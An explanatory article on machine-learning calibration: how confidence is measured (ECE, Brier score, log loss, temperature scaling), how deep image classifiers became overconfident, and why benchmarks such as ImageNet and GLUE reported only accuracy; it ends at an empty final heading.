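# Why machine-learning benchmarks and leaderboards long ignored calibration

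## Calibration and the scores used to measure it

In machine learning, calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often the model is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The idea applies to any system that attaches a probability to its output, such as one that labels photographs or forecasts rain. Calibration is separate from accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Accuracy is usually the main figure reported on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and leaderboards (public rankings of the results).

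Poor calibration can lead a user to skip checks that are worth making. Suppose that checking an answer costs $1, relying on a wrong answer costs $10, and checking always catches a mistake. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 10%. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and reports 80% confidence each time, its user checks every answer and spends $100. If it reports 99% confidence, the user checks nothing and loses $200. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same point about two models that are both right 90% of the time. They call such models "not interchangeable" because users get warning of errors only from a model whose confidence tracks its correctness.

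For years most benchmarks, leaderboards and papers reported only accuracy, so calibration could worsen unnoticed, even though it matters to anyone acting on a model's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the problem as one of adoption. They say the methods exist and most current benchmarks already supply the data needed, but researchers outside a specialist subfield still release models and tests without using them. Ignorance of the methods is a poor explanation for this. Other possible explanations are the way accuracy is calculated, the appeal of ranking models by a single number, changes in how researchers test language models, a belief that poorly calibrated confidence is easy to fix, faults in the calibration metrics, and developers' decisions to withhold their models' probabilities.

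### Confidence and overconfidence

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. For a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list, it is the output probability of the chosen label. An evaluator can measure a language model's confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to the pieces of text in its answer, asking it to state its confidence as a number, or asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer.

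A model's confidence can differ widely depending on how it is measured. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made 554 placement decisions and got 296 (53%) right. Its mean confidence was 97% based on its output probabilities, but 55% when the researchers elicited its belief instead. Claims about a model's calibration therefore need to specify which kind of confidence they refer to.

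Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formal condition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

If a classifier is calibrated, we expect 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 to be correct. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single prediction at 0.7 is always off, by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Ten such predictions are perfectly calibrated if seven are right.

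A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. The simplest measure of either is mean confidence minus accuracy. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model named Laya had a mean confidence of 71.6% in its selected answers but an accuracy of 9.6%, a gap of 62 percentage points.

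When a question has more than two possible answers, calibration usually concerns only the answer the model ranks highest. Lane also lists stricter versions, which require the probability of each class to be right on its own, or the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. These matter where an unlikely outcome would do serious harm, because a model can be well calibrated on its top answer while its probabilities for the other answers are badly wrong.

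### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A model can also be good or bad at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Statisticians call this discrimination. A medical model with good discrimination but poor calibration can rank patients correctly by risk while overstating every patient's risk. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), which uses this example, also cites a review in which discrimination figures were reported for 63% of predictive models and calibration figures for only 36%.

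AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so changing their values without changing their order leaves it the same. In the rheumatology tests, the model Microsoft-Decision-1 reached a respectable AUROC of 0.811, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points.

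A model can also be well calibrated without discriminating between correct and incorrect answers. If it gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, it is perfectly calibrated, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that its correct and incorrect answers get identical scores. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in language models, reports both calibration and discrimination.

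### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

A model rarely assigns exactly the same confidence to two answers, so evaluators sort answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. For each bin, they compute the mean confidence and the accuracy. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy on the vertical axis against its mean confidence on the horizontal axis. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so careful authors print a histogram beside it.

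Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With N answers in total and nₖ of them in bin k,

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

where accₖ is the accuracy in the bin and confₖ its mean confidence. Each bin contributes its vertical distance from the diagonal, in proportion to its size. Zero is the best value. RMS calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps weigh more:

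RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accₖ − confₖ)² )

ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another. Suppose a model answers half its questions at 90% confidence and half at 50%, and is right 70% of the time in both halves. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the simple difference between them is zero, but its ECE is 0.20. The result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins.

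The two models described earlier each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but one always reports 80% confidence and the other 99%. Each model's answers therefore fall in one bin and give one point on the diagram. The 80% model's point is on the diagonal, for an ECE of 0, while the 99% model's is 19 percentage points below it, for an ECE of 0.19.

### The Brier score, log loss and honest reporting

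Two older scores need no bins. Write pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The Brier score is the mean squared difference:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Lower is better for both, but conventions vary, which matters when comparing papers. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that some authors flip the sign so that higher is better. Lane notes that the original Brier score ran from 0 to 2, while the modern version runs from 0 to 1.

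For the 80% model, each right answer adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64, so 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones average 0.160. For the 99% model, each right answer adds only 0.0001 and each wrong one adds 0.9801, so the average is 0.196. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer adds 1.61 at 80% confidence and 4.61 at 99%, and the averages are 0.50 and 0.93.

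A third model, which also gets 80 of 100 questions right, helps show what these scores reward. It reports 96% confidence on fifty questions and gets 48 of them right, and it reports 64% confidence on the other fifty and gets 32 right.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% confident | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always 99% confident | 80% | 0.19 | 0.196 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
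| 96% or 64% confident | 80% | 0 | 0.134 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Every model in the table has the same accuracy. ECE separates the 99% model from the rest, but it is no better for the model with two levels of confidence than for the other calibrated models, even though a user can see from those levels where most of the errors are. The Brier score and log loss reflect both differences.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, make this exact by splitting a mean score into parts:

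mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty, here 0.160, is the score for always reporting the overall success rate. Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if each stated confidence were replaced with the success rate observed at that confidence. Discrimination is how much better those corrected confidences score than the constant report. The total score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, which is 0.036 − 0 + 0.160 for the 99% model and 0 − 0.026 + 0.160 for the model with two confidence levels.

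The same split works on real forecasts. In a solar-flare contest that Dimitriadis and colleagues reanalysed, the ASSA and MCSTAT forecasts had error rates of 27.3% and 27.5%, so error rate alone barely distinguished them. ASSA was well calibrated (miscalibration 0.007) but poor at telling flare days from quiet ones (discrimination 0.035). MCSTAT discriminated better (0.052) but was much less well calibrated (0.034).

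Both the Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if a forecaster can expect no better result than the one from reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose the forecaster believes that an answer is right with probability p, and reports q. The expected score is

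p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on what she reports, and the first is zero only when q equals p. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.99, the sum is 0.0361 + 0.16, or about 0.196, as in the table. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) applies the argument to a model's confidence in its own answers: training or selecting models on a proper score pushes that confidence towards the true chance of being correct.

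Plausible scores, such as the unsquared distance between confidence and outcome, can fail this test. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.32 if she reports 0.8 but only 0.20 if she reports 1, so she can lower her expected penalty by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery find the same defect in what they call the linear score, despite its intuitive appeal.

Log loss is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, and one such case makes the whole average infinite. This happened to ASSA in the solar-flare contest. The Brier score's penalty for a single answer is at most 1.

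Accuracy is a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that, for a yes-or-no event, it depends only on whether the forecast is above or below one half, so forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. That is adequate when the system outputs a fixed decision and all errors are equally serious. Developers of a general-purpose system cannot know how serious each error will be for its users. For such systems, *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) recommends judging the probabilities with a proper scoring rule, because users will base decisions on them and the same error will matter more to some users than to others.

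### Temperature, and why accuracy cannot register it

Most classifiers and language models first compute a raw score for each option, called a logit, and then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. A further number, the temperature T, can divide the scores beforehand:

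probability of option j = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₘ exp(zₘ / T)

where zⱼ is the raw score of option j and the sum runs over all the options. Take three options with raw scores 2, 1 and 0, and leave T at 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their total is 11.11, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now double the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which is the same as setting T to 0.5. The probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the original scores (T = 2) gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At very high temperatures all three approach one third, and as T falls towards zero the top option approaches certainty.

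The largest score stays the largest at every temperature, so the model picks the same option and its accuracy on any test does not change. But if it is right on two thirds of such questions, its confidence is about correct at T = 1 and 20 points too high at T = 0.5. Training that inflated all of a model's raw scores in this way would not change a leaderboard of accuracies.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* shows how large the effect can be in practice. It applied a temperature of 16.5, a type of correction that researchers fit after training, to the raw output probabilities for GPT-4.1's 554 placement decisions. Mean confidence fell from 97.3% to 53.1%, the Brier score from 0.439 to 0.271, and ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. Accuracy stayed at 53.4% because the answers did not change. The remaining ECE reflects groups of answers that were still overconfident or underconfident,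 whose errors cancelled out in the mean. AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference within sampling noise.

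## How calibration worsened in image classifiers while accuracy improved

Neural networks were once among the better-calibrated methods in machine learning. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) tested ten learning algorithms and found that neural networks were among the few whose probabilities needed no correction.

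Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's published study used eight yes-or-no problems, including medical data and letter recognition. They trained each model on 4,000 cases and drew reliability diagrams from separate test cases. Some methods, such as boosted trees, pushed probabilities towards the middle of the scale, while naive Bayes pushed them towards 0 and 1. The neural networks' probabilities stayed close to the observed frequencies. Correcting these probabilities after training improved them slightly on one problem but made them worse on average.

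These diagrams show every method at its best, because the researchers picked the best-calibrated model of each kind for each problem. In a separate comparison, they chose models by their performance on 1,000 held-out cases and scored them with squared error and log loss. Uncorrected neural networks again ranked among the top three, although those scores reward discrimination as well as calibration.

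### What Guo and colleagues measured in 2017

Twelve years later Guo and colleagues reported, "with great surprise", that this was no longer true. Their main example compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had a mean confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016, was much more accurate, but its mean confidence was higher than its accuracy.

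The table gives their CIFAR-100 results for these two networks and two other recent designs, with ECE computed over 15 bins. The last column is the log loss at each network's best temperature.

| Network | Test error | ECE | Log loss | Log loss at best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.92% | 0.049 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 26.45% | 0.104 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 28.00% | 0.150 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
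| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 0.165 | 1.50 | 1.04 |

The 110-layer ResNet made 17 fewer errors per 100 images than LeNet, but its ECE was more than three times as large. Its log loss was still lower because its higher accuracy outweighed its overconfidence, so a researcher comparing the two networks by log loss would have missed the worse calibration. Temperature scaling separates the two effects because it adjusts confidence without changing the predicted classes. The best temperature lowers the ResNet's log loss by 0.45 and LeNet's by less than 0.01.

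How serious an ECE is also depends on the error rate. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a network that is wrong on 6% of images can be overconfident by at most 6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten categories, the 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.046 and an error of 6.2%. If the whole gap between confidence and accuracy was overconfidence, it was about three quarters of the possible maximum. On the same assumption, LeNet's ECE of 0.030, with an error of 15.6%, was about a fifth of its maximum.

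Most of the other networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. On ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that served as the field's main benchmark, a DenseNet had an ECE of 0.063 and a ResNet had one of 0.055. The problem also appeared in networks that classify text, with an ECE of 0.080 on a set of newsgroup posts. The two clear exceptions were Reuters news articles and photographs of house numbers, where ECE was below 0.01, but the networks misclassified only 2 to 3% of the items in those datasets.

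The contrast with 2005 is imperfect because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana studied yes-or-no problems with a few thousand training cases, while Guo and colleagues mostly studied photographs in up to 1,000 categories. LeNet and the ResNet were compared on the same photographs, but they differ in many ways, so Guo and colleagues also varied one factor at a time.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" first examined depth and width, using CIFAR-100. It added layers to a ResNet of fixed width, then widened a 14-layer ResNet. The added capacity could reduce classification error, but expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially. Even the smallest networks tested were somewhat miscalibrated.

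Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, had a similar effect. It helped make very deep networks practical. Adding it to a six-layer network improved accuracy slightly but worsened calibration, at both low and high learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights).

More weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was by contrast associated with better calibration in a 110-layer ResNet. Developers had been using less of it, and the top ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much as models of earlier years. Calibration kept improving as the penalty grew well past the setting that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tuned the penalty for accuracy would set it too low for the best calibration. Guo and colleagues say they "cannot claim causality" for any of these factors.

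### How log loss can rise while the error rate falls

Training a classifier usually means reducing its log loss on the training images. A large network eventually gets almost all of those images right. After that, it can gain little by changing its answers, but it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident in them.

The three-option example from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose a network gives its options raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 on every image, and whenever the top option is wrong, the second is right. Its confidence in the top option is 67%. On training images, where the top option is always right, its log loss is 0.41 per image. Tripling the raw scores would raise its confidence to 95% and reduce the loss to 0.05, so further training increases the scores.

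Suppose the network's error on test images falls from 29% to 27% while the scores triple. The log loss for a right answer falls from 0.41 to 0.05, but the loss for a wrong one rises from 1.41 to 3.05, so the average test log loss rises from 0.70 to 0.86. The network starts slightly underconfident, with 67% confidence and 71% accuracy, and ends overconfident, with 95% confidence and 73% accuracy.

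Guo and colleagues plotted test error and test log loss as they trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and both measures dropped immediately. Log loss then rose over the rest of training, while error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They wrote that the network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". The temperature needed to correct the network also rose throughout training, as it would if the network were growing more overconfident.

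Researchers commonly save a network at many points in training and keep the version that does best on a validation set of held-out images. If they judge by error, they keep a late version, and the error curve doesn't show how overconfident it is. If they judge by log loss, they keep an earlier version that is less overconfident but makes more mistakes. Even calibration specialists still commonly select by error. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), which proposes a training method for better calibration, chose its models by top-1 accuracy "as per norm".

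Judging by log loss has a cost of its own, which Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain by splitting the score in two:

log loss = calibration error + refinement error

Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the confidences. In the three-part split described earlier, it is uncertainty minus discrimination. Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the two were lowest at different epochs. The version with the lowest total loss was not the best on either. They also proved, for a simplified model, that the two errors are lowest at different strengths of regularization, which covers measures such as weight decay that restrain a model during training. This fits what Guo and colleagues saw with weight decay.

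Keeping the late version can therefore be a sound choice if it separates the categories better, but using it without first checking its confidence causes problems.

### The lag from 2012 to 2017

Deep networks took over image recognition after 2012, when AlexNet became the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet contest. (A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image.) AlexNet's first choice was wrong on 40.7% of images. About five years later, in August 2017, Guo and colleagues published the study that made deep networks' effect on calibration widely known. The ImageNet networks in that study were wrong on about 22% of images.

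The problem itself may have been newer than that. Batch normalization dates from 2015, and the ResNet and DenseNet designs were only a year or two old when Guo and colleagues tested them. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) later found that AlexNet was worse calibrated than several newer designs, though it did not establish when calibration began to worsen.

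Researchers could have noticed the worsening calibration sooner. Statisticians had drawn reliability diagrams since the early 1980s, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had used them on neural networks in 2005. Anyone who trained a classifier on log loss could also have computed that loss on test images. Lane quotes the machine-learning researcher Peter Flach complaining that calibration research is three-quarters of a century old, despite the impression recent papers may give.

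Several papers reported part of the problem. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated meaningless images that networks labelled with near certainty. They started from random images, altered them at random, and kept whichever versions raised the network's confidence in some category. A LeNet trained on handwritten digits soon gave 99.99% confidence to patterns that no person would recognize as digits. A version of AlexNet had a median confidence of 88% on images built from regular patterns, about the same as on real photographs. Even after retraining the digit network with the fooling images as an extra category, Nguyen and colleagues could still produce new images that fooled it.

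This result understandably did not change benchmark reporting. Nguyen and colleagues presented it as a difference between human and computer vision. They had searched for images that would produce high confidence, and those images had no correct label, so neither accuracy nor calibration could be scored on them. The experiment therefore could not show whether a network's 90% confidence was too high on an ordinary photograph. Measuring calibration on the standard test set would have shown this.

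Other researchers tried to reduce overconfidence during training. In ordinary training, the target for the right label is 100%, so the loss keeps falling as confidence in that label approaches certainty. Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2016, which lowers the target to, for example, 90% and divides the rest among the other labels. Confidence much above 90% then no longer lowers the loss. Pereyra and colleagues (2017) penalized overconfident predictions directly.

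Both methods were forms of regularization, which is usually meant to improve performance on new data. A developer who adopted one for that reason could judge it by the error rate and never measure calibration. Researchers later tested them as calibration methods too, and *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) compares label smoothing with other methods on ECE.

In 2016, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combined several networks to get better estimates of uncertainty. Minderer and colleagues list that work among the reports of poor calibration in modern networks, so Guo and colleagues were not the first to find the problem. The paper by Guo and colleagues had more influence, perhaps because it compared an old network with a new one and listed a few possible causes. Lane credits it with starting the surge of interest in calibration, and counts about ten new calibration metrics a year since.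 Much of that work stayed among calibration specialists, and in 2021 Minderer and colleagues still wrote that calibration had received less attention than accuracy.

### Newer networks and the supposed trade-off

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that calibration would keep worsening as networks became more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The best results came from two of the newest designs, MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer (ViT), which adapts a network design from language processing to images. Neither uses convolutions, and both were more accurate and better calibrated than the 2017 networks.

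Within most families, larger models still made fewer errors and had somewhat higher calibration error, though this pattern was weaker than before. Longer pretraining (training on a large general collection before the final task) had the same effect, but the amount of pretraining data did not matter much. For one ResNet-based model, the ECE after temperature correction was 0.0185 with both 1.3 million and 300 million pretraining images. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture, the way a network's layers are built and connected, explained much of the difference between families.

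*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* also tested altered images, such as blurred or pixelated ones. Calibration generally got worse as the damage increased, but it held up better in larger networks. In most families, the larger networks therefore went from being worse calibrated than the smaller ones to being better calibrated. The paper concludes that there is "no general trend" for recent or highly accurate networks to be poorly calibrated. It also warns that whether ECE rises or falls with accuracy can depend on the number of bins.

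Four years later, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the trade-off again on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt and the two other current designs tested were underconfident rather than overconfident.

Accuracy usually falls further than confidence on unfamiliar images, so an overconfident network becomes worse calibrated, while an underconfident one can become better calibrated. On a second ImageNet test set, collected in the same way as the first, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

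Hekler and colleagues found a different pattern in medical images. They retrained four of the designs on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. On all four kinds of image, the two convolutional designs, one old and one new, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. When they damaged the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error for every design. They take this as a sign that the ImageNet results came from the training, especially the extensive pretraining on similar photographs, rather than the architecture. This conflicts with what Minderer and colleagues suspected, and neither study settles the question. Hekler and colleagues say that separating the causes would take large-scale training experiments, which they did not attempt.

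Label smoothing may be part of the explanation. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) used it to train current networks to recognize brain tumours in MRI scans. Every network was underconfident on the validation images, and the temperatures that best corrected them were below 1, between 0.58 and 0.68. Label smoothing would be expected to have this effect, because it lowers the training target and the networks got 98 to 99% of the validation images right. On the test images, ECE before correction was 0.062 for a large Vision Transformer and 0.058 for a small ConvNeXt, about the same as Guo and colleagues had measured on ImageNet in 2017.

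Enlarging one kind of network or training it for longer often improves accuracy but worsens calibration, though this is not a general rule. Changing the design or the training method can make a network both more accurate and better calibrated, or turn overconfidence into underconfidence. Readers therefore cannot reliably estimate the change in calibration from an accuracy table, as they could if every gain in accuracy worsened calibration by a known amount.

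Leaving out calibration might still be harmless if accuracy matters much more. Minderer and colleagues tested this by comparing two networks from the same family. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. They gave each network a fixed penalty for abstaining on its least confident answers and a larger one for wrong answers. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%, and they found the same result in the other families they studied.

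But the gap in accuracy was far larger than the gap in calibration, and the test hardly depends on calibration. At a fixed abstention rate, only the order of the confidences determines which answers a network withholds, so inflating them without changing their order would not affect its result. The inflation would still mislead a user who relies on the confidence value to decide whether to check an answer.

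## Why papers and leaderboards settled on one accuracy figure

Three years after Guo and colleagues published their findings, most leaderboards still used one metric, and accuracy was the most common. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, counted the metrics on Papers with Code, a website that compiled published results into leaderboards. Their data covered 3,867 papers and 2,298 benchmark datasets.

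The people who entered these results used 812 names for metrics, including 63 for the F1 score alone. Blagec and colleagues reduced the names by hand to 187 metrics. Accuracy appeared on 38% of the datasets. The next most common metric was precision, the share of a system's positive answers that are right, which appeared on 16%. The site listed only one metric for 77.2% of the datasets, or 70.4% if variants of a metric count separately. Accuracy was the only metric for 83.1% of the datasets that had it, or nearly a third of all the datasets.

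These figures cover only the results that annotators chose to enter on the leaderboards, so the papers may have reported more. The listings also missed at least one metric that a major benchmark used. Blagec and colleagues found no dataset scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which suits data in which one answer is much more common than the other, although the language benchmark GLUE had used it for one of its tasks since 2018.

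Blagec and colleagues mention the Brier score as an alternative to accuracy but exclude probability-based metrics from their discussion. Their main complaint about accuracy is that it can mislead when data is unbalanced. If 95% of cases belong to class A, a classifier that always answers "class A" is 95% accurate. Most of the remedies they discuss, such as averaging the accuracy for each class, also use only the predicted labels. A leaderboard that adopted one of these would have been fairer to rare classes, but it still wouldn't have shown whether models were overconfident.

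Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense did a more recent but much smaller count, using developers' own reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Llama 3. All of the reports included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included a calibration figure. The researchers call their review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

### How ImageNet scored its entries

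The annual ImageNet contest began in 2010. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, credits the contest with popularizing top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels.

The ImageNet contest (2012) let teams submit "a list of at most 5 object categories in the descending order of confidence" for each photograph, because each had only one official label. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a system that named the apple first would not really be wrong. The lists gave the order of the confidences but not their values, so overconfidence did not affect the score.

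After the first year, the organizers kept the labels of the test photographs secret, and teams uploaded a text file of predictions for scoring. The files didn't include probabilities, so the organizers couldn't compute calibration on the test set, and the teams couldn't compute it without the labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' account of the contest, explains that publishing the labels would have made it too easy to tune systems to the test. The organizers also considered running the teams' software themselves, which could have given them the probabilities, but they judged this infeasible with up to 100,000 test images.

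The ImageNet organizers at first computed top-5 error, top-1 error, and a third measure that penalized confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a ship. The entries ranked in the same order on all three, so from 2012 the organizers used only top-5 error. The 2012 results table gives one error figure per entry, such as 0.273 for an Oxford baseline and 0.296 for the University of Amsterdam.

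Calibration could have changed the order of entries. Among the four networks in the previous section's CIFAR-100 table, LeNet had the highest error rate but the lowest ECE. A contest meant to rank entries can reasonably drop a measure that never changes their order, but the organizers could not have discovered a reversal like LeNet's in their own contest because the files contained only labels.

The organizers did ask for confidence values when a metric needed them. In a separate 2012 task on recognizing dog breeds, systems had to give a confidence value for each breed in each photograph. The organizers scored it by average precision, which sorts the predictions by confidence and measures how many are right as the list gets longer. They later used the same metric for the task of finding every object in a photograph. Like AUROC, average precision depends only on the order of the confidences.

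The dog task suggests that the labels-only format resulted from the choice of top-5 error and was not a reason for it. Labels were also practical because any method could produce them. Some of the 2012 entries used support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities. Requiring probabilities would have made extra work for those teams, although the rules do not list this as a reason for the format.

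### How GLUE turned nine tasks into one number

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of nine English tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers run their system on the test sentences and upload the results to a website. The site averages the scores within each task, then averages across the nine tasks, and ranks systems by that overall average. The table shows the calculation for the highest-scoring baseline.

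| Task | Metric | Score | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammaticality) | Matthews correlation | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Accuracy | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrases in news) | Accuracy / F1 | 77.3 / 83.5 | 80.4 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | Two correlations | 72.8 / 71.1 | 72.0 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | Accuracy / F1 | 83.5 / 63.3 | 73.4 |
| MNLI (inference) | Accuracy on two test sets | 75.6 / 75.9 | 75.8 |
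| QNLI (questions and answers) | Accuracy | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| RTE (inference) | Accuracy | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | Accuracy | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| **Overall** | | | **68.9** |

The overall score averages correlation coefficients with percentages of correct answers, so Wang and colleagues were evidently willing to combine quantities with different meanings. But no metric in the table uses a system's confidence in its answers.

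Later benchmarks left probabilities out of their submission files. In a submission to bgGLUE, a Bulgarian benchmark modelled on GLUE, each line holds an example's number and a label. For RAFT, a text classification benchmark, the research organization Ought requires a file with exactly two columns, one for the number and one for the label. Without probabilities, the hosts of such a benchmark cannot later compute calibration for past entries.

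### Rankings, comparisons and reviewers

A leaderboard needs one number to sort by, and GLUE's averaging of task scores and ImageNet's choice of top-5 error both reflect this. That number could have been the Brier score or log loss instead of accuracy, and some contests have ranked entrants by them.

Leaderboards could have shown a calibration figure without using it to rank models, so the need for a ranking does not explain its absence either. GLUE's website also shows results on a set of hand-written test sentences that do not count towards the ranking. The leaderboard for SNLI, another test of inference between sentences, lists the size of each model but does not rank by it.

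Authors also need to compare new results with old ones, and the evidence for this explanation is good. Wang and colleagues took several of GLUE's metrics from earlier work, saying they followed CoLA's creators for one task and common practice for others. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which presented the influential VGG networks, used ImageNet's top-1 and top-5 error. *Ristretto* (2016), a thesis on running networks on cheaper hardware, noted that most researchers reported those two figures.

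An author can copy an older model's accuracy from a published table. Comparing calibration requires the older model's probabilities, so the author has to obtain or retrain the model and run it on the test data. Without this extra work, the first paper to report calibration on a benchmark has nothing to compare its figure with. Even the ECE figures in later papers might not be comparable if the papers used different bins.

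The evidence about reviewers is thinner. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020), citing the researcher Anna Rogers, says that a reviewer may reject a model that does not beat the best existing score, but it does not count such rejections. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a methodological gap, like leaving out basic training settings. Their request implies that reviewers do not usually do this now, but it does not show that a paper with lower accuracy and better calibration would do badly in review.

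Studies of the values expressed in machine-learning papers are consistent with this explanation. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that Birhane and colleagues analysed 100 highly cited papers and found performance among the values in 87% of them. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), names accuracy and efficiency among the dominant values. She argues that these values only seem purely technical and that researchers' preference for them is not politically neutral.

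*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* also describes a feedback loop, citing Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). When researchers reward performance, later researchers choose projects that improve it, and the field becomes still more focused on it. But the 87% figure describes what successful papers contained and doesn't show whether reviewers required it. Performance is also broader than accuracy and could include a good Brier score.

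### What leaderboards reward and what users need

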